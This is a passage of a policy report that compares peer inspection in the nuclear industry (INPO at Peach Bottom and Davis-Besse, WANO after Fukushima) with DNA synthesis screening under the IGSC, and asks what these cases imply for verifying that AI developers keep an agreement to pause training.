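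On 11 January 1988, Pate sent the chairman of the board committee a 12-page letter. He called the crews' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed it on senior management. He noted that shift supervisors and the plant manager had lost their jobs, but apparently nobody at head office had. He arranged for every director to receive a copy and asked the company to give the letter to its insurer, to the other utilities that part-owned Peach Bottom and to the heads of the NRC.

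Austin forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January with a note that it raised "no new substantive issues". On 2 February, the company announced Austin's early retirement, which an NRC official described as a response to INPO's letter (Linville (1988), in *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Status Report*). On 7 March, the company announced that Everett would retire after the annual meeting in April (NRC, *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update*, 1988), though he would remain on the board as chairman of its executive committee (Philadelphia Electric Company, 1988).

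The NRC proposed fines of $1.25 million for the company and $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 operators (Los Angeles Times, *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*). Lost output cost the company far more, bringing the total cost of the shutdown to about $250 million, including the company's share of the fine, by the time the NRC allowed a restart in April 1989 (Los Angeles Times, *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*).

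The two executives seem to have lost their posts because of INPO's letter, but when it arrived, the company had been unable to run either reactor for nine months and needed the NRC's permission to restart them. Earlier warnings had gone mostly to the two men whose management was the problem, and had led to improvement plans. The episode is good evidence that a body run by competitors will confront a large member, but much weaker evidence that it can prevail without a regulator.

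### What secrecy buys and what it costs

INPO's inspectors depend on plant staff to tell them what is going wrong. In return, INPO promises to keep its reports private. Members may not pass them to outsiders or use them to gain a competitive advantage, and they are supposed to keep INPO and its documents out of lawsuits. INPO argues that if outsiders misused its reports, people would be less candid and its inspectors would find fewer problems.

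Critics objected that this kept safety information from the public. The Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, obtained some of INPO's secret reports and compared them with public ones from the NRC. It found various operational problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor made public (Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*). Tom Walsh, co-chair of a campaign to close a nuclear plant in New York State, complained that an industry group had become the industry's watchdog and eliminated the scrutiny that the law guaranteed.

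In 1984, Critical Mass asked the NRC to release safety-incident reports that INPO had given the agency in confidence. The NRC refused, and the group sued. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. The court held that the government can withhold commercial information a company provides voluntarily if the company would not normally release that kind of information to the public. The majority reasoned that companies might otherwise stop volunteering it.

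The ruling let INPO give the NRC information without making it public. But secrecy can also reduce what the NRC publishes. GAO found that the NRC had occasionally not issued a public notice about a possible safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

Secrecy also makes it hard to judge INPO. Peach Bottom is unusually well documented because the dispute ended up in the NRC's files. Outsiders cannot tell how many other plants received a 5 and quietly improved, or how many received an undeserved good grade. They also cannot calculate INPO's detection rate, because they do not know what its inspectors found or missed.

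### The four questions

INPO's inspectors could see almost everything at a plant, including people at work, but only while they were there. Pate had to fight for access to one file. The inspectors never had to search for an undeclared site, because nobody can run a commercial reactor in secret. INPO's record is therefore no evidence that peer inspectors could find a hidden training run.

Most of INPO's evaluators were its permanent employees, working with people on loan from other operators. Nothing in INPO's notes on Peach Bottom suggests that the evaluators went easy on a fellow operator. For most of INPO's history, few operators competed for customers, so they had little to fear from exposing their methods to one another, while AI developers would have much more to fear.

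The company's chief executive learned the full results of an inspection, and the insurer received the report. Other companies' chief executives saw how the company ranked, but INPO treats the details of each plant's evaluation as private. Sharing results this way could suit AI developers well. A rival deciding whether to continue a pause needs to know whether the others have kept their promises, but could manage without the technical findings.

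A bad result at first led to private meetings and more frequent visits. Two executives eventually lost their posts, but only after the NRC had closed the plant, and three years after INPO first warned them. A penalty this slow would come long after a secret training run had finished.

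## The nuclear record: safety gains and missed dangers

US nuclear plants became far more reliable in the two decades after Three Mile Island. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The NRC separately counts "significant events", such as serious failures of safety equipment. These fell from more than one per reactor a year in the mid-1980s to fewer than one a year for every ten reactors by about 2000. Plants also produced much more electricity. Their capacity factor (actual output as a share of output at full power all year) rose from 58% in 1979 to 88% in 2000 and has been around 90% since.

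At the NRC's March 2026 conference, INPO's chief executive, Robert Willard, called the US nuclear industry the best performing in the world by many objective measures. He has an obvious interest in thinking so, but the industry has undoubtedly improved. It is much harder to tell how much of that improvement INPO caused.

### How much of the gain was INPO's doing?

The main rival explanation for the safety gains is federal regulation, which tightened just as INPO began work. Operators changed their control rooms, emergency procedures and training after the accident, partly because the NRC required it. Even INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) credits both industry and regulators with a sweeping response.

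The timing of the gains gives some evidence about their causes. Unplanned shutdowns fell mostly in the 1980s, when INPO and the new federal rules were both taking effect. The capacity factor was still 58% in 1985, and most of its rise came in the 1990s. By then operators had much more experience running their plants, and owners had closed several poor performers, which raised the average. From the late 1990s, many states also opened their electricity markets to competition, and a few large companies bought plants from utilities that had run only one or two.

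In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that those last two changes, market reform and consolidation, were associated with a rise of about 10% in operating efficiency, mainly because reactors were out of service less often and for less time. Every plant in the comparison belonged to INPO, so membership cannot explain why some improved more than others. But the study measured electricity output, which can rise without a plant becoming safer.

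Jack Devanney, a blogger who wants insurers to take over nuclear inspection, thinks much of the rise in capacity factors in the 1980s came from demand catching up after utilities had built too many plants. He also gives INPO much of the credit, particularly for shorter refuelling shutdowns, but does not calculate how much demand and INPO each contributed.

The most direct attempt to estimate INPO's effect seems to be a 1998 modelling study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Camacho reported that the study found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. A model can show how inspections might produce such gains, but its results depend on the modellers' assumptions about how plants would have operated without INPO.

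Nobody can directly observe how US plants would have performed without peer inspection, because every US operator joined. Operators abroad can't serve as a comparison group either, because every commercial nuclear operator in the world belongs to WANO. Researchers could compare countries with stricter and looser peer inspection, but those countries also differ in their regulators, reactor designs and electricity markets.

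The absence of another US meltdown since Three Mile Island is weaker evidence of a fall in risk than it looks. US reactors had run for roughly 550 reactor-years before that accident, and have run for about 4,700 since without another core melting. If the risk per reactor never changed and one meltdown was going to happen in that whole period, the chance of it coming in the first 550 reactor-years was about one in ten. Even this overstates the evidence for a fall in risk, because operators founded INPO in response to the accident, so the meltdown had to come before the reform.

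Case histories can answer the narrower question of whether peer inspection ever changes what a company does. At Peach Bottom, letters and dates link INPO's pressure to the departure of two executives. But one case can't establish how often such pressure works, and the public cases are not a fair sample, because INPO's successes mostly stay private while a serious problem that inspectors miss may lead to a federal inquiry.

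### Davis-Besse: a hole that inspectors could have found

One such inquiry concerned Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck open 18 months before the accident at Three Mile Island. In March 2002, workers there were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, when the nozzle tipped to one side. They found a cavity next to it where acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed for the purpose, was still holding in the reactor's pressurised cooling water.

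The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The water had been leaking through the crack for years. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the company, the industry and the NRC could have prevented the damage.

The plant's own staff had seen the most evidence of the problem. When they filmed the lid during a refuelling shutdown in 2000, some were astonished by "mountains" of boric acid. Much of it was red or brown, a sign that steel was rusting underneath. Workers cleaned off only part of it before the company removed their equipment to keep to its schedule. Managers had also put off a plan to cut larger openings at least 11 times, though these would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean.

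The company's quality auditors then praised the "aggressive cleaning" of the lid. They had relied on paperwork and had not looked at the lid, the cleaning or the videos.

#### What the regulator saw

The NRC stations inspectors at every plant. Its senior inspector at Davis-Besse knew about acid on the reactor lid in 2000, but he did not follow it up or tell his supervisor. He remembered white crystals and trusted the company to deal with them. But the company's report described red-brown deposits, estimated that 15 gallons had come out through openings around the lid, and included photographs.

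Acid was also clogging the building's air coolers, and particles were blocking the filters on its radiation monitors so often that staff planned to change one every other day. In November 1999, a laboratory found that the particles contained iron oxide, or rust. The NRC's inspectors at the plant did not realize that the nozzles were leaking, although the task force concluded that they knew most, if not all, of what they needed to work this out.

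The plant's good reputation made this more likely. Nearly all the NRC staff whom the task force interviewed in the regional office considered Davis-Besse a good performer, and review meetings spent most of their time on plants already in trouble. In 2001, a team checking how well the company fixed its problems chose which ones to examine from a list of short summaries, and the entry for the lid mentioned a leak but not its colour or size. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rapid Regulator Response*, the NRC announced that Davis-Besse was among the country's top performers on the same day in April 2002 that it reported how badly the corrosion had reduced safety margins.

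#### What INPO saw

Much less is known about INPO's view, because it keeps its evaluations private. In April 1994, NRC staff compared an INPO evaluation of Davis-Besse with their own findings and concluded that the two overall assessments of the plant's safety were essentially the same, although the examples differed. This suggests that the two bodies tended to judge the plant in the same way, but it does not show that INPO missed the hole, because the comparison was made years before the worst corrosion.

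The task force also found that some third-party reviews, possibly including INPO's, had noted the plant's long history of leaks and an earlier case in which acid had corroded the nuts on a valve, but none of them connected these facts.

#### The assumption they shared

In 1993, nine years before workers found the hole, associations of reactor owners told the NRC that if a nozzle leaked, workers on routine inspection rounds would notice the acid well before it seriously weakened the lid. The NRC agreed. Engineers also believed that acid on such a hot surface would dry into harmless crystals. Tests had shown that leaking acid could eat away about four inches of steel a year, but few NRC staff knew of the results. The owners' association for this type of reactor never checked whether its members were doing the inspections its argument relied on.

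By late 2001, other plants of the same design had found cracked nozzles, and the NRC wanted Davis-Besse to inspect its own by the end of the year. The company asked to wait until its refuelling shutdown in the spring. Working notes from NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) record that NRC staff saw the company's videos of the lid and then voted on whether to shut the plant. Three wanted to shut it, and 10 to 13 wanted to let it keep running. The NRC allowed it to run until 16 February.

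The staff had pictures of the lid, and most still thought the plant could safely continue operating, so better access alone would not have changed that decision.

#### What INPO changed

INPO treated Davis-Besse largely as a failure of attitudes. In November 2002, it warned operators in a confidential report that putting production ahead of safety might be a wider problem in the industry. The warning became public because someone leaked the report to the New York Times, according to *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer 2002). INPO's slides about its response include weak independent oversight and several missed opportunities among the causes. INPO also made safety culture the theme of that year's conference for chief executives, and said it would discuss the subject more openly and try to get better at detecting the symptoms of a poor culture.

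INPO's 2004 principles urge staff to question assumptions, investigate anomalies and periodically look at them together, and warn against "group-think". Looking at anomalies together might well have exposed the leak at Davis-Besse. But 14 of the 17 members of the advisory group that helped INPO draw up the principles came from the nuclear industry, including one from the company that ran Davis-Besse. INPO was asking people with similar training and experience to become more sceptical of one another.

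The government left much of this work to the industry. In 2003, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety concluded that broader evaluations of safety culture, including managers' emphasis on safety, "belong to the industry". The NRC did not accept until 2009 that the company had fixed its organisational problems.

### WANO before and after Fukushima

Davis-Besse never had a meltdown. The international system of peer inspection faced a harder test in March 2011, when an earthquake cut Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid and a tsunami flooded its backup generators. Without power for cooling, the cores of three reactors melted.

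Nuclear operators founded WANO in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, for much the same reason that US operators had founded INPO. Like INPO, WANO uses experts from other operators to conduct its reviews, but before Fukushima its reviews were less frequent and carried less weight. Its members had to accept a review of each plant only once every six years, according to NS Energy, compared with every two years for INPO, and WANO did not yet have a common grading system. It also lacked the backing of one strong regulator, because its members answer to many different governments.

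The month after the accident, WANO set up a commission to decide what it should change. All 14 members were current or former leaders of nuclear operators or of the industry's own bodies. *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2012), written by WANO's managing director at the time, summarised the commission's five recommendations for WANO: cover more subjects, coordinate its response to emergencies worldwide, make its reviews more credible, become more open, and apply its standards more consistently. WANO's members approved the changes unanimously in October 2011.

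The commission's first recommendation exposed the most important gap, which was that WANO had concentrated on preventing accidents and paid less attention to limiting their damage. Its reviews also did not systematically examine plant design, so a team could have spent weeks watching Fukushima's crews without asking whether the plant could withstand a large tsunami.

Operators already had warnings about natural disasters. Felgate listed a flood at a French plant in 1999, a tsunami at an Indian one in 2004 and an earthquake at a Japanese one in 2007. He said the industry had not made full use of what it had learned from experience, and he asked whether WANO had failed. WANO did fail if its job was to protect the industry from another disaster. But its reviewers may have done their assigned task well, because nobody had asked them to examine the main weakness.

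WANO made substantial changes to its reviews:

| | Before Fukushima | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every six years | Every four years |
| Follow-up | No standard midpoint visit | A visit after two years |
| Main subjects | Preventing accidents in daily operation | Also emergency plans, severe accidents, stored fuel and some aspects of design |
| Head offices | No review required of every member | A review of every member within six years |
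| Result | No common grade | An overall assessment or grade |

Kearney's *WANO expands scope of activities* (2011) reported that WANO was also to impose sanctions on members that did not comply. WANO promised to review its London office and regional centres to make their work more consistent, according to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*, which also reported the wider scope. WANO later said, in an account published by Nuclear Engineering International, that it had completed all 12 projects that followed.

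The reforms did not add a full check on design. WANO said that it had to be "very thoughtful and selective" about which aspects to evaluate, and NS Energy described the project as tricky. Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) reported that reviewers now checked whether plants were properly managing the design features that kept reactors safe. They still did not evaluate the design itself or recommend changes to it. It is therefore unclear whether a WANO team would challenge an inadequate sea wall today.

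More frequent visits also do little to expose deliberate concealment. In February 2012, a mistake during maintenance at South Korea's Kori plant cut off all its mains and backup power for 12 minutes. The plant's manager hid this from the regulator and his head office. A review team arriving a year later could have discovered the outage only by finding a discrepancy in the records or an employee willing to talk.

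### What peers are likely to miss

Inspectors from the same industry are good at seeing how people work. INPO's team at Peach Bottom noticed poor shift handovers and weak supervisors because its members knew what a well-run control room looked like. But experience in the industry can also make a dangerous practice seem normal. If every engineer has learned that dry acid is harmless, a visiting engineer who sees it on a reactor lid has no reason to report it.

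Adding inspectors helps little if they all believe the same fault is unimportant. Comparing the findings of two separate teams will not reveal the fault either if both hold that belief. At Davis-Besse, agreement between INPO and the NRC could have given false reassurance for this reason.

Rival AI developers would have one advantage over nuclear operators in inspecting each other, because a company giving up revenue to keep a promise has good reason to doubt its competitors' explanations. If a rival said that a busy data centre was only serving customers, an inspector from another developer would probably want proof.

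That suspicion would not protect developers from a mistaken belief that suited them all. They might agree to delay pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model, because they believe most dangerous new abilities arise there. If further training of existing models turned out to be just as dangerous, inspectors could correctly report that everyone was keeping the agreement while the danger grew. The inspectors would be checking only what they had been asked to check, as WANO's reviewers did before Fukushima.

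Inspectors would also need to avoid trusting a company because of its reputation. INPO monitors good performers less closely, which makes sense for finding poor practice, but a developer that wants to train in secret has a strong reason to look like the most responsible member. Some inspections should therefore be random, whatever a company's record.

The best protection against a shared assumption is to include people who do not hold it. French operators found a cracked nozzle in 1991 and later replaced their reactor lids, as did operators in several other countries. According to the task force's working notes, NRC staff thought the French were overreacting and never asked them why they were replacing the lids.

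## Case history: DNA makers' promise to screen orders

US nuclear operators pay for a permanent body to inspect them. The companies that make DNA to order chose a cheaper arrangement. They agreed on a rule for checking orders and customers, but they do not routinely inspect one another to see who follows it.

DNA stores genetic information as a sequence of four kinds of chemical unit, usually written A, C, G and T. In gene synthesis, a company builds DNA with the sequence a customer orders, so the customer does not need a sample of the organism the sequence comes from. Scientists use this DNA to develop vaccines, for example. Researchers order it every week from dozens of providers around the world, and competition has pushed prices down, according to *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), a paper from NSCEB, a US commission on biotechnology and national security.

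A DNA maker might refuse an order because the sequence belongs to a dangerous virus or carries the instructions for a toxin. In 2002, scientists in New York State made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA without starting from live virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how that result shifted the policy debate.

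The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) points out that a piece of a pathogen's DNA is generally harmless by itself, and that an attacker would still have to grow and spread the finished agent. But the order is a good point to intervene, because customers must tell the DNA maker exactly what they want before they have it.

### How competitors settled on one rule

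In June 2006, a Guardian reporter bought a small, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London address. Epstein and colleagues think DNA makers probably took the story as a warning that one misused order could damage the whole industry's reputation. The makers also feared breaking a 2004 US law by accident because it defined the smallpox virus so broadly. The law had made unauthorised synthesis of the virus a crime punishable by at least 25 years in prison.

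Seven companies formed a consortium that summer to reduce misuse and to lobby for sensible regulation before anything went wrong. They worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but the consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

Five German firms formed a separate group in 2007 and drafted a code of conduct. Under the code, software would compare each order with a public database, and a human expert would then judge the closest match. This was thorough but expensive. In July 2009, two of the largest makers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster and cheaper but less comprehensive method, an automatic check against a fixed list of worrying sequences with no human analysis. The journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics objected that the proposal was weaker than what many firms were already doing, and its backers had withdrawn it by September.

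On 19 November 2009, GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron Biotechnology, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in announcing the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). The trade magazine GEN reported that the five produced 80% of all synthesised genes, so an agreement among them was enough to cover most orders.

The 2009 dispute shows that competition can weaken a joint scheme before anyone has a chance to cheat, because firms also compete over what the rule should require. AI developers negotiating a joint slowdown would each have a reason to favour the definition of "slow" that restricted them least. The cheaper screening proposal failed partly because other firms already screened orders better and could point to their own practice.

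### What members promise

The founders' announcement, IGSC's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, set out a Harmonized Screening Protocol with five parts:

1. **Sequence screening.** Members compare the complete sequence of every synthetic gene order with the consortium's own Regulated Pathogen Database, and with at least one of the large international databanks.
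2. **Customer screening.** Members check who is ordering. They supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine government laboratories, universities, non-profit institutes and companies doing legitimate research.
3. **Record keeping.** Members keep records of their screening and their dealings with customers, so that someone can later reconstruct what happened to an order.
4. **Refusal and reporting.** Members turn down orders that fail the checks and report suspicious ones to the authorities.
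5. **Regulatory compliance.** Members follow the laws that apply to them, such as export controls on dangerous biological material.

Software does the first comparison, but that is rarely enough to decide whether to fill an order. When it finds a worrying match, it flags the order for a person to examine. That person may ask the customer what the DNA is for and whether they have permission to handle it.

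The consortium revised the protocol in 2017. Diggans and Leproust (2019), who worked for the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, write in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* that members now also agree not to make any sequence whose closest match is the smallpox virus. By early 2026, the protocol closely matched the US health department's voluntary guidance, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

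The smallpox clause is a promise not to do something, which is usually the hardest kind to check. An outsider could check this one fairly easily by placing a test order and seeing whether the company refuses it. The test works because a DNA maker normally acts only when a customer asks it to. An AI developer can start a training run without any outside request, so no test order would reveal whether it was keeping a promise to wait.

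#### Who joins, and why

The consortium had 23 members by April 2022. It now has 36, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 law paper. Companies that earn more than $5 million a year from gene synthesis can become voting members. Smaller companies, universities and non-profit institutions can join as non-voting members.

IGSC members' estimated share of the world market has stayed at about 80%, even as their number has risen sevenfold. The newcomers may be small, the rest of the market may have grown just as quickly, or nobody may have measured the share properly. EBRC attributed the estimate to the IGSC itself and said that the true proportion of synthetic DNA that anyone screens was unknown.

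Companies get practical help from joining. *Screening State of Play*, a study based on interviews with DNA makers, found that they valued the shared pathogen database, which saves each firm from building its own. Members can also warn one another about suspicious orders and get advice as government policies change. New companies seemed to find that advice especially useful.

These benefits should limit adverse selection, because a firm that does not intend to screen has little use for a better database. But the consortium's name also has commercial value. The University of California advises its staff to check that a supplier meets the IGSC's criteria or offers comparable protection, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*. A firm can therefore want to be a member even if it does not intend to keep screening properly. The main safeguard against such firms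 is the consortium's admission test.

### A test on entry and none required afterwards

Companies must pass a test showing that they can screen sequences before the IGSC will admit them. EBRC found in 2022 that the IGSC did not require members to retake the test, and that members instead committed to following the protocol.

The entrance test was limited. *Workshop Report* (Beal, Carter and colleagues, 2022) records a discussion among experts from industry, government and universities about how to test screening software. The IGSC had two sets of test sequences for new members. One was a small set of sequences that governments control, and the other contained 1,000 sequences, most of which governments do not control. Neither was meant to be comprehensive, and both were "significantly out of date".

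Diggans and Leproust write that the consortium also uses the admission process to help companies build their first screening systems. This can help new firms that want to screen but don't know how. It also means that a firm may be most careful, and have the most help, when it takes the test.

The IGSC does not appear to have introduced compulsory retesting since. In *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, Beal and Alexanian (2025) wrote that the field had no agreed way to verify whether any provider was screening effectively, and that it still needed to develop audits and regular proficiency tests, among other things. There also seems to be no public record of the IGSC expelling a member, and without retests it would have little evidence for doing so.

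Suppose every member's system works on entry, but each year one working system in 20 develops a serious fault that nobody notices, perhaps because the firm has stopped updating its software. After ten years, about 40% of the systems would be faulty. If the consortium tested every system every two years, as often as INPO visits a nuclear plant, and members repaired every fault, no more than about 10% would be faulty at any time.

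INPO's visits also cover much more than a retest would, because its evaluators watch people at work. The IGSC's entrance test checks whether a system can recognise certain sequences, so a DNA maker could pass it and still let a hurried employee approve a flagged order without reading it. An inspector could look for this by checking a random sample of past orders from the records that members already promise to keep. DNA makers' promise is therefore fairly easy to inspect, but they have gone without regular inspections.

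### How outsiders have tested the promise

The most direct test of screening is to order something that a careful company should question. In 2024, a team led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) placed test orders with 38 providers, and 36 shipped.

That is a poor result for the industry, but the total does not separate IGSC members from other firms. A shipment also doesn't show whether the company missed the sequence or noticed it and decided that the customer was legitimate. The second may not be a failure, and if it is, it needs a different remedy from the first.

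#### Comparing screening tools

Researchers can test the software separately by giving it sequences with agreed answers. Agreeing on the answers turned out to be difficult. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* (Wheeler, Bartling and colleagues, 2024) describes an IGSC working group's attempt in 2023. Four developers of screening tools ran their software on the same public sequences, from a group of viruses, a bacterium and a group of fungi. Two DNA makers also took part.

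A tool could flag a sequence as worrying or clear it as harmless. The group labelled a sequence "Flag" if at least one tool flagged it and none cleared it, and "No Flag" if at least two cleared it and none flagged it. The group made flagging optional for some sequences that were unique to a regulated pathogen but had no clear link to disease. When one tool flagged a sequence and another cleared it, the group discussed the evidence and tried to agree.

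The tools agreed on essentially all the viral sequences and flagged nearly every one. They conflicted on 11% of the bacterial sequences. They conflicted on less than 2% of the fungal sequences, but about five-sixths of the consistent judgements there fell into the optional category, meaning the answer was unclear.

Some of the differences reflected commercial choices. A company that makes huge numbers of cheap, short pieces of DNA may want few flags, because each one costs money to investigate. A company selling a small number of expensive products can afford to be more cautious.

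This exercise is the closest that DNA makers have come to peer inspection, because competing developers ran their tools through the same test and compared the results. It also has the weakness that Davis-Besse exposed in the nuclear industry. The labels came mainly from the tools and the people who built them, so if all of them wrongly classified a sequence as harmless, the test would score a tool as correct for clearing it.

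#### Testing without seeing customers' orders

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked with DNA makers and tool developers to produce a small blinded test set. In a blind test, the company runs sequences through its software without knowing which ones should be flagged, then returns the results to the examiner. The examiner counts the dangerous sequences the software missed and the harmless ones it flagged.

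The examiner never needs to see a real order, which protects customers whose sequences may be trade secrets. Two non-profits, IBBIS and SecureDNA, have been running pilot projects in which companies use NIST's test sets to show that their systems meet a basic standard. Alexanian works for IBBIS, so her and Beal's case for this kind of testing is partly a case for her employer's work.

A small test can identify a bad system but can't prove that a system is excellent. Suppose the test set contains 50 dangerous sequences. A system that misses 6% of them on average has only about a 5% chance of catching all 50. But a system that misses 1% has about a 60% chance of a perfect score, so it would often look the same as one that misses nothing.

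Participants in the 2022 workshop had two other concerns about shared tests. Developers might tune their software to the test, so that it scored well there but worse on real orders. Companies might also do no more than meet the minimum standard. Examiners can reduce the first problem by drawing new sequences for each test from a larger, private collection. The second is harder to solve because a company gains little commercially from exceeding the standard.

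Screening also depends on how a company uses its software. A company's software might flag 95% of dangerous sequences. If the company ran it on 90% of orders and its staff made the right decision about 80% of those flagged, it would stop only 68% of dangerous orders (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8). Only a test purchase or an inspector inside the company could reveal that overall rate, because the blind test measures just the software.

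### Agreeing on what counts as a failure

A common test took so long to develop largely because nobody had defined failure precisely enough. Governments publish lists of dangerous organisms and toxins, but makers receive orders for sequences, and many genes in a dangerous bacterium do routine jobs and also occur in harmless relatives. A company that refuses to make these genes loses honest customers, but if it makes them, it could face a penalty if officials later disagree with its judgement. Beal and Alexanian argue that this gives even responsible firms a reason to oppose strict enforcement.

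They helped set up the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a group of about two dozen organisations, to deal with this problem. It sorts sequences into those a company should flag, those it need not flag and those on which experts disagree. Examiners would grade companies only on the first two categories. In the IGSC group's earlier work, experts had agreed on whether a sequence was harmless or potentially dangerous in 76.4% of cases. They disagreed about 5.1% of sequences and considered the rest too poorly studied to classify.

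This lets enforcement begin before experts have settled every hard case, and it removes a company's best excuse for failing. The danger is that industry will put too many sequences into the disputed category. Beal and Alexanian want industry to lead the work partly because identifying harmless sequences cuts its costs. That incentive could also make it too lenient, so they want security officials to review the results.

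AI developers could use a similar division in an agreement to slow down. They might agree that one very large training run is a clear breach and that serving existing customers is not, but leave some smaller experiments in dispute. Inspectors could then start work on the clear cases. But developers would have an incentive to move as much work as possible into the disputed category, so the agreement would need a way to keep that category small.

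### The cost of screening when rivals do not

Screening costs money mainly because people have to investigate the flagged orders. Suppose software flags one order in 50, and a scientist who costs the company $80 an hour spends 90 minutes on each. That adds $2.40 to the cost of an average order. If the company makes a $10 profit on a $100 gene, screening takes almost a quarter of the profit. As the price of DNA falls, the same 90 minutes of work takes a larger share of the profit.

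Companies can also lose customers who want their DNA quickly and dislike answering questions. Refusing an order may achieve nothing, because the customer can take it to a company that does not screen. Beal and Alexanian call this "provider shopping". It makes biosecurity a weak-link problem, like a joint pause in AI training, because even if 80% of the market screened perfectly, a determined buyer could order from the rest.

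Careful firms therefore have a commercial reason to want everyone else to face the same rule. Jason Gammack, chief executive of the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, wrote an article titled *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA makers joined scientists and security experts in signing an open letter calling for a law to make screening compulsory. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed it, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, one of the letter's organisers.

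DNA makers that already screen orders would gain from a law that imposed the same cost on their rivals, but the law would also stop dangerous buyers from turning to companies that don't screen. The makers' support for such a law suggests that IGSC membership had not brought them enough extra business to offset the cost of screening.

### From voluntary guidance to verification

Governments relied for years on the industry's goodwill. The US government first issued guidance in 2010, the year after the IGSC published its protocol. It did not try to make screening a condition of research funding until 2024, and even then it let suppliers declare their own compliance. Nineteen organisations publicly did so. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the 2024 rules, and the replacement did not appear until 5 November 2026.

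| US federal rule | Whom it binds | How officials check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance of 2010, revised in 2023 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | No routine check |
| Framework of 2024 | Buyers with federal life-science funding | Suppliers declare that they comply |
| Policy of November 2026 | Buyers with federal life-science funding | NIST verifies screening systems and tests suppliers |

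Under the new policy, federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 units of DNA or RNA with a system that NIST has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules also cover benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

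NIST will also "red-team" suppliers, testing them as an adversary might. A buyer that breaks the rules could lose its federal funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation.

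An earlier proposal, EBRC (2025), called for outside testing only of the part of screening that experts thought they could measure. Federal grantees would buy only from companies that had passed an outside test of sequence screening. For customer checks, record keeping and reporting to the police, companies would just declare that they followed good practice while NIST and others developed ways to measure these things.

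The new policy's biggest gap is that it does not cover purchases made with private money. A supplier with no federally funded customers still has little reason to pay for screening. The policy also assigns much of the work to NIST, but only if NIST has the funding. Bills in both houses of Congress would go further. One, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require every company selling to US customers to screen orders and would check compliance through audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

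The UK published voluntary screening guidance in 2024. The European Union was still discussing what to do in late 2025. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies want to sell to American customers. The rules would have the most influence on companies with many American customers, and hardly any on those that sell only in their own countries.

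### What the consortium could see, and what followed

The IGSC could see how an applicant's screening system performed on a set of test sequences, but it has no routine way to see what happens to real orders after that. Outsiders can learn more from a test purchase, but only about how the company handled that order at that time.

People from the industry set the entrance test. Competing tool developers later compared their software, and NIST and two non-profit organisations have since taken on much of the testing. Each step has moved the work away from peer inspection and towards third-party audit or government inspection. The industry still supplied much of the expertise, because governments did not have enough of their own to judge individual sequences.

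IGSC membership is public, but it shows only that a company once passed a test. More openness is risky in this industry, because naming every company that fails would show a dangerous buyer where to order. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030, but they also want to keep secret which providers might let an order through. The US government will nonetheless publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, because buyers need to know whom they can use. AI developers could share inspection results more freely, since telling rivals that one company had broken a pause would not help a terrorist.

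The consortium does not admit applicants that cannot screen orders, but there is no public sign that a member has ever been penalized for poor screening. From October 2027, a supplier that loses its federal approval will also lose its federally funded customers. That could hurt it far more than losing its place in the consortium, and its competitors will not decide whether it keeps its approval.

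## Statistical and randomised studies of whether inspection changes conduct

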